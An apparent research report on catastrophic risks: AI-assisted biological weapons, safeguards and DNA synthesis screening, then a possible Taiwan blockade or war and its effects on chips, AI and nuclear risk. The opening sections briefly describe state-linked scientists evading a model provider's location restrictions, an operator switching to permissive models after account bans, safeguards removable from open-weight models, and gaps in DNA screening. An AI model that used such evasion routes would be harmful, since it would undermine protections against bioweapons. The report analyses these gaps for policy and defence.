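| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Research work and progress reports | Largely let it through |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant to cause harm. Research into the changes that let bird flu infect mammals could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create one. Finding the gene that lets a poxvirus evade the immune system could help someone weaken the virus or strengthen it. A model given only the scientific question cannot reliably infer the user's purpose.

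Apart from the science, it was suspicious that the users hid their locations and that the toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. But anyone in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to hide their location to use it, whatever their research is for. Even the scientists may not know how others will use their work. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

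These cases are weak evidence about the risk that Righetti modelled, because they involve working scientists with links to states rather than lone attackers. Anthropic also chose them because they were notable. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. The cases do show that some scientists in sensitive fields evade restrictions to use these models, and that state programmes could benefit from AI in ways that estimates for lone attackers do not cover.

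### Safeguards on AI models

The experts in the 2025 survey thought that safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. When they imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median forecast for an epidemic rose to 1.25% a year. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also kept the weights of frontier models private and protected the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's rules, and if major economies required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk and cut the ten-year chance of an epidemic from about 12% to 4%.

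Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations for dangerous content and block it. In the bird flu case, they left the researcher with older models that gave mostly clerical help. Classifiers are less useful against experts doing ambiguous work, because Anthropic designed them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. A classifier strict enough to stop the venom project would also have stopped a search for new painkillers.

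For this reason, Anthropic wants to restrict the most advanced biological help to trusted users, whose identity and institution it can check. That should stop most anonymous amateurs. It would work less well against a state programme, which can supply scientists with real credentials. Rejected users may also turn to other models. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the chikungunya case, the platform's operator returned within days and began sending biology questions to more permissive models.

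Safeguards are less reliable on open-weight models because users can remove them. The experts' 0.4% forecast assumed that frontier models would have closed weights, so it does not apply if anyone can download an equally capable model. Some developers also train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, which does not carry over the stronger model's safeguards. Anthropic found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological abilities even when the copied conversations contain little biology.

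Safeguards on closed models can therefore give defenders more time, but how much depends on how soon comparable open models appear. After that, protection would depend mainly on defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

### Checks on synthetic DNA

One such defence is synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check each order and the customer's identity. An attacker advised by AI would still need to obtain the physical material. Many suppliers already screen voluntarily. In the survey data Righetti used, the median expert thought only about 10% of science and engineering graduates could obtain the DNA for a dangerous virus, even without a legal requirement to screen. A large group of experts put the figure far higher, some citing private tests of suppliers.

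AI companies and DNA makers both support making the checks compulsory. On 3 June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed an open letter to Congress, along with scientists, security experts and former White House officials. The letter asked for mandatory screening and for suppliers to keep records of their orders, which would help investigators trace an attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed. AI companies have an interest in a remedy that puts most of the work on another industry. DNA makers would have to do that work, but responsible suppliers also have a commercial reason to want a common rule, since they now compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks.

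Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill to do this, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), on 29 January. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Neither it nor H.R. 10197, a House bill on the same subject introduced in August, has passed. If they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A narrower bill on technical standards for screening passed the House in July, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025).

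The White House has mandated some DNA screening without Congress. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains a policy issued on 5 November 2026, which will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, will have to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.

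The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, including the lone attackers in Righetti's model. Many suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but those without federally funded customers have little reason to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports several scientists' comments on other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the minimum order length leaves a way around the checks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves older benchtop machines in use, and that some ways of making a dangerous pathogen don't require synthetic DNA.

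Even supporters of screening expect it to be imperfect. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which include more than 80% of suppliers screening and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a randomly chosen supplier would catch it 72% of the time. The rate would be much lower if attackers could find out which suppliers did not screen, so another target is to keep attackers unsure which ones do.

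### Detection and preparedness

Other defences limit the damage after a release. Early detection gives authorities more time to isolate cases, while vaccines and well-prepared hospitals reduce deaths. In Righetti's AI scenario, halving the death toll of an epidemic would cut expected deaths from 14,000 to 7,000 a year. These defences would work just as well if the attacker had used an open-weight model or no AI at all.

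Preparedness also helps against natural pandemics, which are probably more common than engineered ones. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 each killed about a million people or more. For this reason, Gronvall argues for spending more on vaccines and hospital readiness, and describes DNA screening as only one of many tools.

Such measures are harder to put in place than a rule for DNA suppliers, because they involve many institutions and cost money even in years when nothing happens. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats detection, response, resilience and the tracing of attacks to their source as parts of one system. The ability to trace an attack might deter a government that fears retaliation, but it would do little to stop someone who expects to die. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026)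 describes the US biosecurity system as "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

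## What would a war or blockade over Taiwan do?

A year-long blockade of Taiwan would cut off more than half of the world's most advanced chips and cost trillions of dollars, but it could kill far fewer people than a severe pandemic. An invasion would do more economic damage, and if the United States fought to defend the island, there would be some risk of nuclear war. AI development would slow down in either case. US officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, though some worry about the years after that.

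### Making an AI chip

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but don't own the factories that make them. They send their designs to a contract manufacturer, or foundry. Its factory, known as a fab, uses a lithography machine to print the pattern onto a disc of silicon, etches the pattern, adds new material and repeats the process dozens of times over several months. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it (Kumar, 2026, *Why chips have become the world’s most contested resource*).

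In a step called advanced packaging, a factory mounts the finished processor beside stacks of very fast memory chips so that data can move between them quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of the fabrication and much of the packaging. An AI chip needs all these stages, so a shortage at one can hold up the rest.

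Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). Kumar puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at more than 90%. The two sources probably define "advanced" differently, since TSMC has the fewest rivals in its newest processes. Other countries can't quickly copy TSMC's success just by spending money, because its engineers have spent many years learning to get a high share of working chips from each silicon wafer, and many of its suppliers are close by.

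TSMC is building up a second base in Arizona. Its first fab there uses a 4-nanometre process (the number labels a generation of technology, and lower is newer). Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that this fab was already contributing to profits by July 2026, and AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) describes its output for Apple. The second fab should start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027. TSMC plans to install equipment in the third from September 2027 and had begun preparing the site of the fourth by July 2026. It broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026 but has given no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

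TSMC has committed $265 billion to the United States. Its chairman announced another $100 billion at the December ceremony, although *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that formal statements still give the lower figure. The plans include advanced packaging plants (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). These plants matter as much as the fabs, because a processor made in Arizona is little use in a crisis if it has to go to Taiwan for packaging.

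### Quarantine

China could put pressure on Taiwan without starting a war. In a quarantine, its coast guard might announce customs inspections and turn back selected ships. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that a blockade is an act of war but a quarantine is not (CSIS, *Report Launch*, 2025). China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so it could present the inspections as ordinary law enforcement, which would make it harder for other governments to justify a military response.

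Chipmaking could continue as long as enough fuel and materials arrived. Fuel is the weak point because Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. Taiwan News reports that in most of CSIS's war games, natural gas ran out within ten days. A quarantine aimed at gas tankers could therefore cause power shortages in under two weeks, even if every container ship got through.

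China would largely control how long the inspections lasted, since it could tighten or relax them at will. FDD (2025), a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies on an exercise that included an energy quarantine, concludes that China's advantages would shrink if Taiwan withstood the initial pressure. Taiwan's government is more confident. Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the economy ministry dismissed a warning from Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy.

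### Blockade

A full blockade would stop nearly all trade with Taiwan, including exports of chips and imports of the materials for making them. Bloomberg Economics expects that stocks of chips elsewhere would run out within weeks. Electricity would fail more gradually. CSIS calculated that if nothing got through and Taiwan had made no special preparations, coal would run out in the ninth week, cutting electricity to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services. Oil would run out by week 26, leaving electricity at 16%. All manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops at the 20% level, according to a report quoted in Isegoria's *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity* (2025).

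Some ships would probably get through a blockade, but with heavy losses. CSIS ran 26 war games on a blockade, using models of shipping, combat and energy to calculate the results week by week. In one game, Chinese forces attacked ships offshore while the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys. Taiwan's electricity fell as low as 35% of normal but recovered within 20 weeks. By then the United States and Taiwan had lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and each side had lost dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft. Recovery would be much harder if China also bombed the power grid, as Russia has done in Ukraine.

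In five of the games, the players could choose how much force to use. Most were reluctant to escalate, but they made small moves to send a signal, and their opponents responded in turn. Defense News (2025) reports that the navies fired on each other in all five games, though some teams managed to stop before the violence reached its highest level. China would therefore risk a war even if it chose a blockade to avoid one.

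Bloomberg Economics assumes that a blockade would last a year, to make comparison with other scenarios easier, but expects that it would be broken or lifted much sooner. Even if the fabs were undamaged, restarting exports after they had stood idle could take months.

### Invasion

An invasion could stop chip production almost from the start. In Bloomberg Economics' scenario, China disguises some preparations, then fires missiles at Taiwan and perhaps at nearby US bases. It also blockades the island. Many military targets are close to industrial areas, so even accurate missiles might damage fabs. Cyberattacks could cut the fabs' power, and engineers might refuse to work during a siege.

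Taiwan's fabs might be useless after a war, whoever won. Kumar describes reports that ASML can disable its machines remotely, and says the United States has considered evacuating TSMC's engineers. An article in a US Army journal advocated bombing the fabs to keep China from getting them.

Taiwan's defences would probably collapse quickly without American help. If the United States did help, the fighting would last longer and spread further. Bloomberg Economics thinks it could plausibly last a few months, though it again models a full year. Trade between the United States and China would end, and the fighting would disrupt ports and shipping lanes across East Asia.

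### The cost estimates

Two cost estimates that often appear together, $2.7 trillion for a blockade and $10 trillion for a war, come from separate studies. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, published the blockade estimate in June 2023, and its Global Peace Index for that year explains the method (Vision of Humanity, 2023). Bloomberg Economics published the war estimate in January 2024, in an article that The Columbian reprinted. A later Vision of Humanity article presents both estimates as the institute's own. Bloomberg updated its figures in February 2026.

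| Fall in output in the first year | Higher tensions (Bloomberg) | Blockade (the institute) | Blockade (Bloomberg) | War (Bloomberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.2% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| World, in dollars | about $0.2 trillion | $2.7 trillion | about $5.9 trillion | $10.6 trillion |
| Taiwan | not given | 40% | 12.5% | 40% |
| China | 0.6% | 7% | 8.9% | 11% |
| United States | 0.2% | just under 1% | 3.2% | 6.6% |

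The institute's estimate covers only lost trade. It assumes that countries lose 40% of their trade with Taiwan and 15% to 20% of their trade with China, and that every 1% of GDP in lost trade reduces output by 1.25%. Taiwan's trade equals 79% of its GDP, so its loss is:

0.40 × 0.79 × 1.25 ≈ 40%

This method leaves out how a lack of chips would affect factories elsewhere. The institute cites an estimate that they could lose up to $1.6 trillion in revenue.

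Bloomberg's estimate depends mainly on chips. It assumes that factories can't replace Taiwanese chips, so output of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60% in a blockade. In a war, that output falls by 75% outside China. If production stopped in every industry that depends on chips, a war would reduce world output by more than 15%. Stockpiles could reduce the loss, but a crash in AI share prices could increase it. The war estimate also assumes that nobody uses nuclear weapons or attacks the Chinese or American mainland.

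Bloomberg's 12.5% estimate for Taiwan in a blockade looks too low. The model covers chips, trade and financial markets but doesn't separately account for power cuts, and CSIS's calculations suggest that a complete blockade would shut down the island's factories after about two months.

Still, every figure in the table is well above $100 billion, the Delphi study's financial threshold for a catastrophe. If losses came at a constant rate, a blockade would pass that threshold in about six days on Bloomberg's estimate and two weeks on the institute's. Even the scenario of higher tensions would cost about twice the threshold in a year.

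The blockade games produced thousands of casualties, far below LEAP's threshold of more than 800 million deaths. Taiwan's entire population of 23 million is less than 3% of that threshold. A worldwide recession would also kill people, especially in poor countries, and these models don't include those deaths. Even so, it is hard to see how a conflict over Taiwan could reach the threshold without nuclear weapons.

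### From invasion to nuclear war

McGuire and Ottinger, in *Formosa*, estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities:

37% (China invades within ten years) × 50% (the United States intervenes) × 5% (the war becomes nuclear) ≈ 0.9%

The first figure comes from about 800 forecasters, but McGuire's own estimate is 25%, which would lower the result to about 0.6%. The 5% is McGuire's guess. Nuclear powers have often accepted defeat in a conventional war, as the United States did in Vietnam. In a war over Taiwan, neither the United States nor China would be fighting for its survival. But an American strike on anti-ship missiles might also destroy some of China's nuclear missiles. China might then put the rest on alert, and the United States could mistake that for preparation to launch.

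McGuire and Ottinger treat a nuclear war as a catastrophe on LEAP's scale because they expect both sides to use much of their arsenals. If half of such wars stopped after a few explosions, the risk of a catastrophe would be half as large.

War games can show how a conflict might become nuclear, but not how likely that is. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) describes 15 games about a Chinese invasion. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and the Chinese team feared that defeat would threaten Communist Party rule. American diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to discourage the Chinese team from using them. The larger US arsenal did not affect the Chinese teams' decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*. Taipei Times (2024) reports that once either side had used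 nuclear weapons, neither could achieve complete victory.

The more successful the United States' conventional defence of Taiwan is, the closer China comes to the kind of defeat that made nuclear use tempting in the games. Cancian's findings suggest giving China a way to withdraw that its leaders could survive politically.

CNAS (2023) describes two smaller exercises run by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Both Chinese teams made nuclear threats at the start to keep the United States out, and one later hit Guam with a low-yield nuclear weapon after American attacks on the Chinese mainland. The center's later study, CNAS (2024), found that a long war would make limited nuclear use more appealing to China and hard for the United States to manage.

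An exercise in the Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* was somewhat more hopeful, with participants thinking that nuclear fighting could stay below the level of a large strategic exchange. But they saw particularly strong pressure on the American-led side to use nuclear weapons first in the region, whereas in Cancian's games that pressure fell mainly on China when it was losing. The organisers had written nuclear escalation into the scenario, so the exercise cannot show whether a real war would become nuclear.

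### How likely is a conflict?

Much of the public debate has focused on 2027. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the region, told Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. US officials also believe that Xi Jinping ordered the Chinese military to be ready to take the island by 2027, which is different from planning to invade. In October 2026 General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said that he still treats 2027 as a deadline for preparing his own forces, not as a forecast, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

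US officials have become less worried about an invasion in the near term. In their annual assessment in March 2026, US intelligence agencies said that China did not then plan to invade in 2027. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that by 1 October, US officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. Purges have disrupted the Chinese military and left only two active members on its seven-seat top commission. China also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election brings in a friendlier government. One official expects tensions to rise that year if the ruling party wins again.

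These officials spoke anonymously and gave no percentages. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics similarly judged both war and a total blockade improbable for now, but thought the risk of conflict was rising. It considered a further increase in tension the most likely of its five scenarios.

Commentators disagree about how much weight to give China's preparations. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) argues that many observers overstate the danger. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) points to ferries that China has modified to launch armoured vehicles, equipment for landing troops without a port, and a rapidly growing missile force. This equipment is good evidence that China wants the option of invading, but China would build much the same equipment if it mainly wanted to frighten Taiwan into a deal.

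The 37% in McGuire and Ottinger's calculation may therefore be too high, and they warned that some of their figures were already slightly out of date. But it covers ten years, while the official reassurance covers little more than one. If the chance of invasion were 10% instead and the other figures were unchanged, the risk of nuclear war would be 0.25%. Swift thinks analysts spend too much time on the likelihood of each scenario, because it depends on world events at the time. That is reasonable advice for a military planner, who has to prepare for every scenario, but a funder choosing between Taiwan and pandemics needs to consider how likely each one is.

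### What would happen to AI?

A conflict would slow the growth of the world's AI computing power but leave most of the existing stock intact. Suppose, with invented figures, the world has 100 units of computing power and would normally add another 100 over the next year. If a war cut new production by three-quarters, the total after a year would be 125 units instead of 200. Companies could still train models, but training and customer use would compete for a supply that was growing much more slowly.

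Estimates of the recovery time range from months to 15 years, largely because they describe different kinds of damage.

| What has to recover | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exports from intact fabs that stood idle in a blockade | Months | Bloomberg Economics |
| Other companies' technology, to TSMC's level | 20 months | Report cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* |
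| Taiwan's lost production capacity, at a cost of $350 billion | 3 years | Estimate cited by Vision of Humanity |
| World production of processors, after a fall to the level of the early 2000s | About 15 years | Discussion cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* |

The 15-year figure assumes the world loses Taiwan's engineers and specialist suppliers along with the buildings. It now looks too pessimistic as a central estimate, because the Arizona fab is working and TSMC has some experience running an advanced plant abroad. The 20-month figure may be too optimistic for AI chips, since a company that matched TSMC's technology would still need the factories, packaging and memory to produce the chips in quantity.

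It is harder to say who would gain an advantage. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, argues that the United States might keep much of its lead over China. Both countries depend heavily on Taiwan, but in a war the United States would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. It would also have TSMC's Arizona plant and Intel's fabs. China's factories are less advanced, but a war might interrupt them less, so the advantage would depend on which country could expand domestic production faster.

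China probably couldn't gain much by capturing TSMC, because it would need the cooperation of the company's engineers and supplies from countries that had imposed sanctions. It might gain more from a settlement in which the United States agreed to relax export controls or give China access to Taiwanese chips, either after a blockade or in return for China lifting one. A short crisis with little fighting could then help China's AI industry more than a successful invasion would.

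The same essay criticises AI forecasts for leaving out a war or assuming it would be about AI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, China considers acting against Taiwan only because it is falling behind in computing power. But Xi might want to settle China's claim to the island in his lifetime regardless of AI progress. The reasons US officials gave in October 2026 fit this argument, since they concerned purges and elections. Whether competition over AI makes war more or less likely is a separate dispute.

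According to the essay itself, the argument deserves less weight if one is confident that AI will be well on the way to superintelligence before 2030. The new US assessment also weakens the argument, because it moves the period of greatest danger to 2028 and later. The two timelines now overlap so much that it isn't safe to assume either very advanced AI or a conflict over Taiwan will come first.

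A war that began over Taiwan's elections could also turn into one over AI. According to the essay, if leaders came to see AI as decisive during the fighting, there would probably be attacks on fabs and data centres, secret government projects and little room for safety research. The essay adds that severe enough sabotage between the two countries might significantly delay advanced AI.

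## Does rivalry over AI chips make war more likely?

Rivalry over AI chips probably adds to the risk of a war over Taiwan, but nobody has measured by how much. China and the United States both depend on the island's chip factories, which gives them some reason to keep the peace. Export controls and new factories abroad may be weakening that reason. The risk would grow if either government came to believe the other was about to gain a permanent lead through AI. But China's claim to Taiwan has little to do with chips, which limits how much of the risk this rivalry can explain.

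### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. China would hesitate to start a war that could destroy factories it also needs, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend them.

Valuable factories are also worth capturing. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) accept that if TSMC could make its chips entirely from Taiwanese supplies, China would have more reason to invade, because it could catch up at once by taking over the factories. But a conqueror would lose the foreign machines, chemicals and software that TSMC needs. They therefore think the whole supply chain, which no country can reproduce alone, protects Taiwan more than its factories do.

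Past wars partly support this. Pham and Scholten found that trade still deters armed conflict, but that what countries trade matters more than how much. Russia's large energy exports didn't stop it from invading Ukraine in 2022, and it found other buyers with manageable disruption. In the Second World War, Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields and could use the oil. A state that captured a chip factory and lost its suppliers could not replace them or use the factory.

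These cases help explain why ordinary trade fails to prevent wars, but they are weaker evidence that the chip trade will prevent one. No earlier conflict involved a product that every large economy needed and that came mostly from one small island. Countries that build complicated products together also tend to be on good terms already, so it is hard to tell whether trade kept them at peace.

Dependence can even lead to war. The political scientist Dale Copeland, whose theory Pham and Scholten discuss, argues that dependence keeps the peace only while leaders expect trade to continue. If they expect to lose access to something vital, they may fight to secure it. In the summer of 1941, the United States, Japan's main supplier of oil, cut off those supplies, and Japan attacked that December.

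### What export controls change

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as a way to limit China's AI computing power. They could weaken Taiwan's silicon shield, because China would lose less from a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories if it already couldn't buy their best chips. Such a war might even narrow the United States' lead over China in AI, because American AI companies depend more on those factories.

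The US is tightening some chip controls after loosening others. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the government approved licences to sell China more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, although the records list them as "Approved, not shipped." The House committee that released the records highlighted four Chinese buyers. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing.

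In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) explains that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a US licence, unless an American company runs the data centre. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences.

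The rule also caps such data centres at 12 million units of "total processing performance" unless the department approves more, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, and far too few to train a frontier model. China called the controls "economic coercion".

China's own chips can't yet fill the gap. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and will reach 141,000 by early 2028. A separate Epoch AI comparison puts the site at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

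Huawei is short of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine times over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios shows Nvidia producing about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and still about 100 times as much in 2028. Software is another obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and Chinese developers are likely to prefer Western chips when they can get them.

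China would therefore lose less AI computing power in a war than the United States would. But its economy would still suffer greatly, because Taiwan also makes chips for phones and other electronics. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2026, after more than three years of export controls, that a blockade would reduce China's output by 8.9%, which suggests that the controls have left most of the economic deterrent in place. China also couldn't relieve its chip shortage by conquest, as Japan could with its oil shortage in 1941, which weakens the comparison between the two.

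Supporters of the controls worry more about losing the American lead. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically before 2028 or 2029. The Commerce Department says rented computing power could support Chinese military programmes, cyber operations and weapons development. If so, controls might prevent a war by making China less confident of winning one.

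How long that would last is uncertain. Brundage and Werner (2025) write in *America First Meets Safety First* that the controls have slowed China's progress but can only postpone the arrival of very powerful Chinese AI. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports experts' view that American pressure could speed up China's move to domestic chips. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, if China does become self-sufficient in chips, it will have less to lose in Taiwan, whatever the United States allows it to buy.

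### Would factories in America weaken the shield?

The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029. If they did, the United States would have less reason to fight for Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that the policy has already reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States and raised doubts about whether Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack.

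Chip production will probably move out of Taiwan slowly. Taiwanese officials have called moving 40% of capacity "impossible". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* casts doubt on whether TSMC's Arizona plants will make a meaningful difference before the competition over AI reaches a decisive stage. Meanwhile, demand for AI has made the United States more dependent on the island. Nvidia's latest AI platform alone relies on 150 suppliers there.

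The investment might also strengthen America's commitment to defending Taiwan. The Stimson Center thinks closer ties between companies could reinforce the silicon shield. That possibility worries Goldstein (2026), who welcomes the Arizona factories in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* but fears they will work like a large bribe, giving the United States a financial interest in defending the island. Goldstein thinks protecting TSMC is no reason to fight a nuclear power that cares much more about Taiwan than the United States does.

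A weaker American commitment to Taiwan could make a Chinese invasion more likely but a US-China war less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an invasion over ten years is 10% and the chance that the United States would intervene is 50%, so the chance of a US-China war is 5%. If new factories reduced the chance of intervention to 40% and a bolder China was 12% likely to invade, the chance of war would fall to 4.8%. If the chance of invasion rose to 14% instead, the chance of war would rise to 5.6%. People who care mainly about Taiwan's freedom and people who care mainly about nuclear war could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same factories.

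### Attacking before the balance shifts

War destroys things, so two governments that agree on who would win should both prefer to divide whatever is at stake without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments still fight. One reason is that they sometimes disagree about who would win. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake because they would not have believed its claims, and proving those claims might have revealed its plans.

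AI could create similar disagreements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A government might also not know that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its forces.

Governments that agree on the odds of winning can also go to war if one can't trust the other to keep a deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause this problem. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A has a 60% chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A. In a year, A's chance will fall to 30%. Fighting will then be worth 70 − 10 = 60 to B, so B will accept nothing less. B could promise now to take less, but nobody could make it keep that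 promise later. A therefore does better by attacking now, which is worth 50, than by waiting and keeping at most 40.

More generally, a deal fails when:

fall in A's chance of winning × value at stake > cost of war to A + cost of war to B

| | Large shift | Small shift | Large shift, costlier war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning now | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A's chance of winning later | 30% | 50% | 30% |
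| Cost of war to each side | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Value to A of fighting now | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Most that A can keep by waiting | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Outcome | War | Peace | Peace |

These figures assume that A would keep everything the two sides save by not fighting. If B took some of the savings, a smaller shift could be enough to cause a war. Doubt about the shift makes war less likely. If A thought B's plan to grow stronger had only a one-in-five chance of working, A would expect its chance of winning to fall by 6 points instead of 30, and it would wait.

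In this theory, neither side has a reason to attack if the lead stays the same. US senators have cited estimates that China's best AI is six to nine months behind America's. If both governments expect the gap to stay the same, China gains nothing by fighting this year instead of next. A sudden leap to AI far beyond human ability could create a reason to attack, and export controls could also make war more likely if they made a steady gap grow.

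The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to such a leap and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. But the leap would have to be extraordinary, because superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other countries' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation (Katzke and Futerman, 2025, *The Manhattan Trap*). In later work that Rendall and colleagues cite, Fearon thinks that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligent system from doing this.

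Nuclear weapons also make a preventive war much harder to justify. If each side would lose 500 in a nuclear war, five times the value of everything in dispute, no shift in power could make one worthwhile. A limited attack is more tempting. If it had a 5% chance of becoming nuclear, the expected loss from nuclear war would be 25 for each side, or 50 in total. Leaving aside the attack's other harms, that is less than the 60 that A would lose if its chance of winning fell from 60% to zero.

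Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack over it. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing project. However, they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a strategic setback, and think a government would be more willing to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

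Better information would not always make war less likely. Powell observes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became more certain of Hitler's aims. Similarly, inspections of AI laboratories would calm a government if inspectors found nothing, but could confirm its fears if they found a project close to success.

The United States could instead try to convince China that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten China's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such a promise is hard to believe. A penalty for breaking it that seems large today might look trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger, and future leaders might not share the intentions of those who made the promise. But a modest reduction in Chinese leaders' fear might be enough to prevent an attack if they already doubted that a decisive lead was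 possible, or that the United States would abuse one.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

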